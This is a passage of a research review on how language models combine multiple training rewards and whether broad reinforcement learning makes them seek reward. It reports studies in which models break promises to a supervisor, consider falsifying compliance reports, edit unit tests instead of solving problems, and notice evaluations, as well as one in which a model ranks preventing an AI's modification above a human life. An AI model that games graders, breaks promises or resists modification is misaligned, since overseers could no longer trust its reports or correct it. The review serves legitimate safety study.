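| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperforms GRPO here only in the largest model, although its advantage looked general in the GDPO paper. At the smaller sizes, the two methods are within about 0.2 points of each other.

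Other proposals change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) lowers a reward's weight as the model masters it, and reduces to GDPO when that adjustment is off. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights by stage of training, after finding that a correctness reward stopped varying early while a formatting reward kept varying. *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to the rewards' variance. If these methods work as intended, they make training more efficient, but they leave no single set of weights to report.

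The people whose judgments a reward is based on can also change how they weight its attributes. Reflection had human raters judge Beam's answers on nine attributes every two weeks. Coverage of the request influenced their overall preference most when the checkpoints were weak, and focus mattered more as the model improved. Reflection periodically recalibrated its judge model to match the raters' changing preferences.

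### Prompts that drop out of the mixture

A task's share of the training data also acts as a weight, and it can shift without anyone changing it. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, so many training programs discard it and sample another. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, point out that a task's effective share is then proportional to its intended share times the fraction of its groups in which rewards differ.

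In an experimental run at Gnani.AI, an Indian company, the stated weights differed from the mixture the model actually learned from. The run was meant to draw 70% of its prompts from open-ended tasks scored by a judge model and 30% from tasks with a checkable answer. The judge's scores varied within every group of answers to an open-ended prompt, so the program kept all of those groups. It discarded 35 to 49% of the checkable groups because the model solved those problems nearly always or almost never. If 42% are discarded, the checkable share falls from 30 parts to about 17, and the mixture becomes roughly 80:20. By the same reasoning, the 5% share of safety tasks in one of Beam's training mixtures is only a nominal weight, and the effective weight could shrink during training if the model came to pass nearly all of them.

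### The order of training

Many training runs use their signals one after another, and the order affects the result even if every signal gets the same number of steps. Suppose training starts from model weights θ and takes one gradient step on loss L₁, then one on L₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients at θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes with θ.

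1. The first step leads to θ − ηg₁.
2. At that point the gradient of L₂ is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁.
3. The second step therefore leads to θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁.
4. In the reverse order, the same argument gives θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₁g₂.

Subtracting the two results gives

θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂),

with an error of order η³. Mathematicians call the bracketed quantity a Lie bracket. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, brought it into the theory of deep learning and suggested that it might be connected to forgetting. When a network trains on both tasks together, the corresponding harmful term depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which is the usual test for gradient conflict.

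An example with one parameter shows how a small effect of training order can become large. Let L₁ = (x − 1)²/2 and L₂ = (x + 1)²/2, so L₁ is lowest at x = 1 and L₂ is lowest at x = −1. Start at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. A step on L₁ moves x to 0.1, and a step on L₂ then moves it to −0.01. The reverse order ends at 0.01. The difference is −0.02, exactly as the formula predicts. With 50 steps on each loss instead of one, the two orders end at about −0.99 and 0.99. Training on the sum of the losses would have left x at 0. Both losses had equal weight, measured by number of steps, but training on them in stages gave nearly all the influence to whichever came last.

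Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the connection on small image classifiers. He split each of three image datasets into five two-class tasks, then trained networks on one task followed by another. For step sizes up to 0.01, the measured gap after one step in each order was between 99% and 100% of the predicted gap. Over whole training runs, the amount a network forgot about its first task had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 with the difference between the two orders. Kwapong notes that this correlation is nearly guaranteed by construction, because a network that learns a task last ends up near its best performance on that task.

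More usefully, the bracket helped predict forgetting. After the first task, Kwapong stored the network's weights, the task's gradient and its 20 most important directions of curvature, then discarded the data. He used these to estimate the bracket during the first 20 steps of the second task. When the tasks had separate outputs, forgetting was slow, and the estimate ranked the runs by eventual forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard measure based on how far the weights had moved in directions important to the old task.

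Forgetting was much faster when the tasks shared outputs. In one run, accuracy on the old task fell from 99% to about 16%. The stored summary quickly went out of date and did no better than the standard measure. The bracket also failed when the network had only half learned the first task. These networks had a few hundred thousand parameters and were trained with plain gradient descent, which language-model developers rarely use. The formula is therefore a good explanation of why order matters, but it can't yet be used to predict what a large model will forget.

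### Conventions that no reward protects

A signal from an earlier stage has no weight in a later one unless the developer includes it again or penalizes movement away from the starting model. What the model learned from it can then drift. One example is the model released by Raj and colleagues, which has about 32 billion parameters and works in English and eight Indian languages. Its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, and none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

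After this training, the model answered in English on 91.7% of questions in an Indian-language reading test, up from 8.7%. English answers had earned about 0.17 more reward on average during training, mostly on structured outputs and workplace tasks. The Price equation implies that a trait correlated with reward in this way will spread, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. The model could apparently still read the languages, since accuracy roughly doubled among its answers in the right script, though these were probably not a typical sample.

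A sibling model started from the same checkpoint and trained on a mixture that included a language reward. Its score on the reading test rose from 36.5 to 50.4, while the released model's fell to 17.2. The sibling also had a new set of instruction-following tasks and a penalty for repetition, so the language reward may not explain the whole improvement. But the comparison shows that the loss came from the choice of rewards and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause it.

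Following a convention more consistently can also look like a gain in ability. The released model's score on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but its accuracy on boxed answers hardly changed. Raj and colleagues calculate that 94% of the gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in the box where the checker looked for it.

### Training experts separately and merging them

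One response to all these difficulties is to keep the signals apart, as Reflection did with its two copies of Beam. It calls the coding, mathematics and search copy the agentic expert and the helpfulness and safety copy the alignment expert, and it merged them through on-policy distillation:

1. A third copy, the student, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The program picks one expert as the teacher for that answer, with probabilities that depend on the kind of task.
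3. At every position in the answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The update reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's.

The student got no reward at this stage, so there were no reward scales to reconcile. The agentic expert always taught mathematics, coding and search, and the alignment expert always taught conversation, safety and admitting ignorance. They split instruction following and long documents evenly, and some tool-use tasks 60 to 40.

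Suppose a student is learning to choose between two answers, and the program picks the first teacher with probability r. The student that minimizes the average divergence has log-odds equal to r times the first teacher's plus 1 − r times the second's. In the earlier example with two opposed rewards and a penalty of strength b for leaving the starting policy, an expert trained only on the first reward has log-odds of 1/b, and one trained only on the second has −1/b. The student's log-odds are therefore (2r − 1)/b, the same as joint training with a weight of r on the first reward would produce. Under these ideal conditions, merging experts is another way of choosing a weighted sum, with the teachers' shares as the weights.

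However, the effective weights of those shares depend partly on response length. Reflection averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a coding attempt of 50,000 tokens counts as much as a hundred conversational answers of 500 tokens each, if the student is equally far from its teacher on both.

The merged model kept most of what both experts could do.

| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
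|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |

Before distillation, Reflection had fine-tuned the student on both experts' training examples and on answers the experts generated, but that alone didn't bring it up to their level. The results show that merging works, but Reflection reports no comparison with a model trained on all the rewards jointly, so they don't show whether merging is better. Merging lets a team tune and test each expert without affecting the other, but it requires two reinforcement learning runs and a further stage of training. The student may also inherit any unwanted behaviors the experts learned from their graders.

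An older method takes less compute and averages the networks themselves. The 2023 paper *Rewarded soups* proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then taking a weighted average of the copies' parameters. Developers can change the mix afterwards without more training, whereas distillation has to run again for each new mix. But the averaged network may not behave like an average of the copies. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two parameters, the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both output 1, while their average, (1.25, 1.25), outputs about 1.56. The method relies on copies from the same starting point staying close enough together for this difference to matter little.

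Raj and colleagues used both methods to repair an experimental model. Training against a judge had improved its coding and general knowledge, but the model had begun to wrap short factual answers in whole sentences, which lowered its scores on four reading tests. Averaging its parameters equally with those of its parent recovered 41% of the loss, while distilling from the parent recovered 84%, even though the prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Averaging kept more of what the model had learned from the judge, and distillation made the model worse in some other areas, including by 2.6 points on an instruction-following test. Since one of the two models was the other's parent, the result may not apply to two specialist models.

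After merging, the student may also simply act like one expert or the other, depending on what the prompt looks like. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tests for it by hiding hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models reasoned about as well as before, which is evidence against a strict division. But they sometimes ignored a small change to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they showed the behaviour taught by the alignment expert. Reflection concludes that some features associated with the agentic expert's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained". So a prompt that resembles a coding task can bring out the coding expert's habits even when the user asks for something slightly different.

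## Does broad reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

A model that can work out what each grader rewards depends less on its developer's stated weights, because it can adapt to each grader. On the general-strategy view, training on many kinds of task tends to produce such a model. This is hard to test because, whenever the grader rewards helping, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model whose goal is to help its user.

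Whether a model cheats also doesn't establish whether it seeks reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. The game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking its test results, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

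### Opposed beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader and tests whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Meinke supervised the project, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models sometimes treat such a statement as a test. One model called it a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

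A single false belief would still be ambiguous. Python programmers can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. A model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. The documents therefore set the grader against somebody else:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and another in which these preferences are reversed.
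2. A language model expands the descriptions into about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each world.
4. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

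If R₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and R₂ is the rate when the other party does, the grader gap is

log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Measuring the gap in log-odds makes an effect easier to see when the rate of a behavior is already close to 0% or 100%. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% counts as only 0.16.

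Two other style choices in the experiments were whether to use single or double quotation marks and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The experiments set the grader against the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law on code clarity.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that this copy had learned its role poorly, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before the fine-tuning. If they are right, a change in the gap during training is better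 evidence than its size in any one model.

### What changed during o3's training

They then measured four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, one for every combination of a pair of parties, a style and a direction. They tested each copy on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these put the model in an ethically awkward position, such as having to decide whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of its code.

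The grader gap, averaged over the 14 evaluations, grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents, those gaps should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explains the growth in the grader gap.

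The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller and less certain on longer agentic exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

Another experiment used documents about honesty instead of style. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gaps calculated from these rates.

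| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. It then usually kept its promise, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who tested honesty only where the model expected honesty to be graded would have seen it break its promise just 9% of the time.

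In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasons that the unit tests will fail unless it uses the tool, and then it makes the promise and breaks it. That looks like a goal and not only a habit, but written reasoning can't be used to measure how common such goals are. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, but their behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader to very different degrees.

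o3 is not the only model with signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Steering the network away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This is useful support because it comes from a different developer and a method that needs no false beliefs.

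### Narrow training can have the same effect

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The researchers compared each with its original version, averaging the difference between R₁ and R₂ over the three opponents.

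| Model | Before training | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than the trick itself. Redwood's staff independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which fits the numbers.

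Redwood used one kind of task and one kind of grader, and the measured tendency to seek reward still more than doubled in gpt-oss-120b. Variety is evidently not required for this increase when a grader is easy to fool, at least in models that have already been through their developers' own training. Variety may still affect how far the tendency spreads, but Redwood's tests can't show this because, like the training, they consisted of programming tasks. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a study of open models that had only three exploits available, includes a related conjecture that a model can memorise three exploits, but a more varied set might force it to learn a general habit of looking for them.

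### What the measurement leaves open

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues report a probability of 1.000 that the average grader gap rose against each opponent, but that figure covers only the randomness in sampling answers from the finished copies, not how the result might vary if OpenAI repeated the run or the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. Eighteen of the 36 copies at each checkpoint involved the grader, which offers some protection against one odd fine-tuned copy but none against an odd training run.

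The researchers note that their tasks were mostly short and simple, and that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does. They also note that fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in unintended ways, and that they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned copies on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

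They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, which is consistent with the separate-habits view. A model might think about graders when it sees a programming task with tests and rely on other habits in conversation. All 14 main evaluations involved code, so they can't show whether reward-seeking is a general strategy or a habit specific to coding.

The method also doesn't reveal whether a model seeks high grades for their own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same team, describes today's cases as probably the former. It proposes testing this by using the documents to change what a model believes about the consequences of displeasing a grader. If a model is pleasing graders to protect a longer-term aim, it should stop trying to please them once it believes they can't affect that aim.

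### The null result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 for an AI safety course project and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, is much less capable than a frontier model, and a model has to understand its own situation fairly well to reason usefully about graders. The amount of training probably differs greatly too, although OpenAI hasn't published the figure for o3. As an example of a large run, Reflection trained Beam for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The checkpoints also cover different stretches of training, since Højmark and colleagues compared points within one run, while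 vigji compared Olmo before and after.

Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 300 answers per copy and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two copies is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 answers per copy, it is still more than 4. The original Kimi K2.5's average gap of 2 points would be too small to detect at either sample size, but a gap like the late o3 checkpoint's 78 points on promise-breaking would be obvious from a few dozen answers.

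Larger samples don't help if the model fails to use what it has learned from the documents. Højmark and colleagues' models often failed to bring up the implanted facts during harder tasks, even though they could state them correctly when asked. The team revised its documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and warns that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor.

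The Olmo result is therefore decent evidence against an effect as large as the one in o3, provided the model absorbed the documents, but weak evidence against a small one. It still counts against the simplest form of the general-strategy view. Olmo's reinforcement learning covered several kinds of task, including mathematics, code and instruction following, so moderate variety is apparently not enough to produce a large, easily measured tendency to side with the grader.

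More reinforcement learning seems to make Olmo more likely to mention that it might be in a test. According to *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 had the same starting model and training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 mentioned that it might be in a test roughly twice as often. Noticing a test could help a model choose actions that please whoever grades it, but a model can notice a test without doing that.

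### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Similar training could also produce different results if the starting models differ. Reflection used a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage to predict how the behaviour would change during Beam's training. The reward advantage is the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus the average reward of answers without it.

The covariance in the Price equation depends on how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns. With equal reward advantages, early training increases a behaviour found in half of all answers about 13 times as fast as one found in 2% of them. If Olmo seldom reasoned about graders before reinforcement learning and o3 already did so often, the same rewards could have had very different effects on them.

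The number of environments may also matter less than what they contain. Suppose reasoning about the grader has an advantage of 0.1 in ten environments because their graders are easy to exploit. Adding 40 environments where this reasoning wastes tokens, giving it an advantage of −0.05, brings the average advantage to (10 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.05)/50 = −0.02. If the model reasons about graders equally often in every environment, and the effects of training in one environment carry over fully to the others, this more varied mixture discourages reward-seeking.

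### Whether a broad strategy can be a good one

On the general-strategy view, the winning strategy doesn't have to be reward-seeking. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. They wrote synthetic conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP tour in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

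One model was trained on 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% of these conversations. A baseline with the same starting point and amount of compute used only ordinary data. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

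In the most informative version, the 5% came only from health conversations. That model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks and of deceptive reasoning. A model whose 5% excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. The models evidently learned something more general than good behavior in one domain, even though the signal was a small share of training.

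That general lesson could be a disposition to behave well, but a reward-seeker might also score better on the same evaluations. If it learned in training that graders reward candour and caution, it would show more of both whenever it suspected it was being graded. The fall in cheating at code is some evidence against this explanation, because a reward-seeker should still cheat to pass the tests. The evidence isn't decisive, since a model might recognise the evaluation and avoid cheating for that reason.

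Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push their models towards bad behaviour. The model trained on all the domains resisted hostile prompts better than the baseline, and it kept more of its good behaviour after fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They say the causes of these effects need further study. An obvious next step would be to fine-tune this model on the documents with opposed beliefs. If it stayed honest even when it believed that graders reward dishonesty, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

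Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, with publicly available data and code. Their results on two other models were much weaker. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Each run was short, with 100 updates of 512 answers each, or about 51,000 answers, so the weak results are little evidence of what longer training would do.

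### Separating variety from amount

Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks or graders, so the rise they found between early and late checkpoints of o3 shows the effect of more training in that run. We would expect such a rise if the run had diverse tasks and graders and that diversity mattered. But long training on a few exploitable tasks could also produce it, and Redwood's models are some evidence of this.

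The follow-up from Højmark's team proposes that training strengthens a model's preference for reward over intent whenever the model notices that the rewarded action differs from the intended one and takes the rewarded one. If so, the number of these conflicts matters rather than the variety of environments, and a hundred environments with accurate graders might do less harm than one with a bad grader. The team expects inoculation prompting to slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, because it makes these conflicts less noticeable.

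Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of the same starting model on different numbers of environments and for different lengths of time, as in this example.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Comparing 10 environments with 100 at the same total number of attempts would measure the effect of variety at fixed compute. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition makes a prediction about this comparison. Comparing 100,000 attempts with a million on the same environments would measure the effect of the amount of training. Spreading a fixed total over more environments leaves less practice in each, so the first comparison changes practice per environment as well as variety. Comparing 10 and 100 environments with 10,000 attempts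 in each would help show whether that matters, although it also changes the total.

The experiment should draw its environments at random from one pool, so that the larger set isn't also easier to exploit. It would also need parallel runs with graders that the model can't fool, because the conflict account predicts little reward-seeking there at any level of variety. It should count different graders as well as different tasks, because a model can exploit a thousand varied programming problems with one idea about the grader if they all use unit tests.

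Afterwards, the researchers would instil opposed beliefs in every trained copy and measure the grader gap on tasks outside the pool, including some that involve no code. Each cell of the table would need several runs. If repeats of the same run had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, about five runs per cell would give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 between two cells. Nobody knows the actual spread, since the o3 study had only one run.

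No published study seems to have run this experiment on a large language model. The comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 varies the amount of training on the same data, but it measures how aware the models are of being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept compute fixed and varied whether 5% of the data came from one domain or many. The other 95% was the same broad mixture, so total variety hardly changed, and they measured good behaviour instead of reward-seeking.

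Olmo's developers have released separate reinforcement learning datasets for mathematics, code and instruction following, along with a mixture, all for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training one copy of the model on each of these for the same number of attempts would be a first version of the experiment that takes relatively little compute. But a model that small might not seek reward under any of these conditions, and then we couldn't conclude anything about the effect of variety on a frontier model.

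## Do models act on one consistent set of priorities?

Under the weighted-objective view, a model will trade one value against another at the same rate in every setting. If it has instead learned habits tied to particular contexts, the rate could vary from one setting to another. Researchers can check whether the rate varies in a finished model without knowing how its developers trained it.

### The trade-off-rate test

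Suppose two answers to a coding question score (3, 1) and (1, 2) for helpfulness and caution, and the model picks the first. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on caution, then 3w + (1 − w) is greater than w + 2(1 − w), so w is above 1/3. In a medical conversation, the same model picks an answer that scores (1, 2) over one that scores (4, 1). Then w + 2(1 − w) is greater than 4w + (1 − w), so w is below 1/4, and no single weight fits both choices.

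A change in the rate alone would not rule out a single utility, because extra helpfulness may add less utility when the helpfulness score is already high. But these two choices rule out any single utility that rises with both scores, even a curved one. Such a utility ranks (4, 1) above (3, 1), and to match the first choice it must also rank (3, 1) above (1, 2). The model should therefore have picked (4, 1) in the medical conversation.

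Noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model picks (3, 1) over (1, 2) 60% of the time and (4, 1) over (1, 2) 70% of the time. One utility with some randomness explains both rates, but a researcher who asks each question once will see the model pick (3, 1) over (1, 2) and then (1, 2) over (4, 1) 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. The test therefore needs to repeat each question many times.

The setting may also change what the scores mean. An extra point for caution might reflect a reminder to back up files in the coding answer but a warning about a drug interaction in the medical one. A model with a consistent concern for its users would give up more helpfulness for the drug warning. Ideally, researchers would keep the outcomes fixed and change only the setting.

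### Forced choices over 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence for consistent priorities comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

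P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into a probability near 1.

The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with 25% for a model that chose between each pair at random. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require.

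Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's utilities implied a rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

None of those changes gave the choice a different purpose, so they didn't test whether exchange rates stay the same across settings. A low rate of cycles is also easier to achieve when many pairs on the list have one clearly better option, since almost any sensible ranking puts the asteroid below the kayak.

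### How the format of a question affects the answer

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. Regardless of the labels, it took the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as a way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. In support of this, they found that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

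Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more sceptical of such measurements. They asked five models 180 opinion-survey questions and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted the answers, scored from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries. They also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when indifference is an allowed answer. Forced choices may therefore make a weak preference look like a firm value.

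A model's answers to different types of question can also imply different utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one utility, measured in dollars, could explain a model's numerical answers to several types of question. No single utility could do so for any of the six models tested, and the disagreements between answers sometimes reversed which offer a model preferred.

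However, wording may matter less than these results suggest. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models to generate preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Their results depended more on the model than on the prompt's wording.

### The same choice in different tasks

The most direct test of exchange rates is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). It had five models choose between every pair of 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, in five settings. In one setting, the model got only the question. In the others, it chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing, and gave 122,500 answers in all.

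The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues measured the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. To see how much a rate varied, they divided its largest value across the five settings by its smallest.

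| Model | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, median pair | Rank comparisons that differed significantly between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 29.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 33.0% |

The medians average 2.47, but they compare the highest and lowest of five estimates. The typical shift between two settings was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Small errors can also change the ratios a lot when a utility is close to zero. If the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the exchange rate doubles. But random variation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In a related test of how Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries, 37% of comparisons between settings differed significantly, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in sampling temperature, which controls how random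 a model's output is.

Some of the shifts would matter for safety testing. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked, for six of seven world regions, preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings, including the question on its own.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed exchange rate in the preferences models express, but weaker evidence against a single underlying goal. A model whose only goal was to write what each user expected would also choose differently for Reddit and for a teacher. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user. The outcomes also weren't scores from the models' training graders, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how the models trade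 those scores against each other.

### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test much like the (3, 1) and (4, 1) example. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then paired each version with each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes and had models choose between the two, with 20 trials per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it.

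Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never fell as the outcome improved. In an example from the MINT Lab, where two of the researchers work, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared levels of human happiness with saving one alligator. Its chance of choosing happiness fell at two points as the level rose. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but their choices in other comparisons did not consistently reflect this.

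The 59.5% figure makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a single small dip makes a curve fail the test. On average, a rising curve explained about 93% of the variation in the results. The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning switched on, but its average curve was notably flat, so some of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring the improvements.

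Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined whether noise around one ranking could explain inconsistent choices. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of independent noise affects every item, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all of the tests, seven open-weight models violated this condition more than the noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

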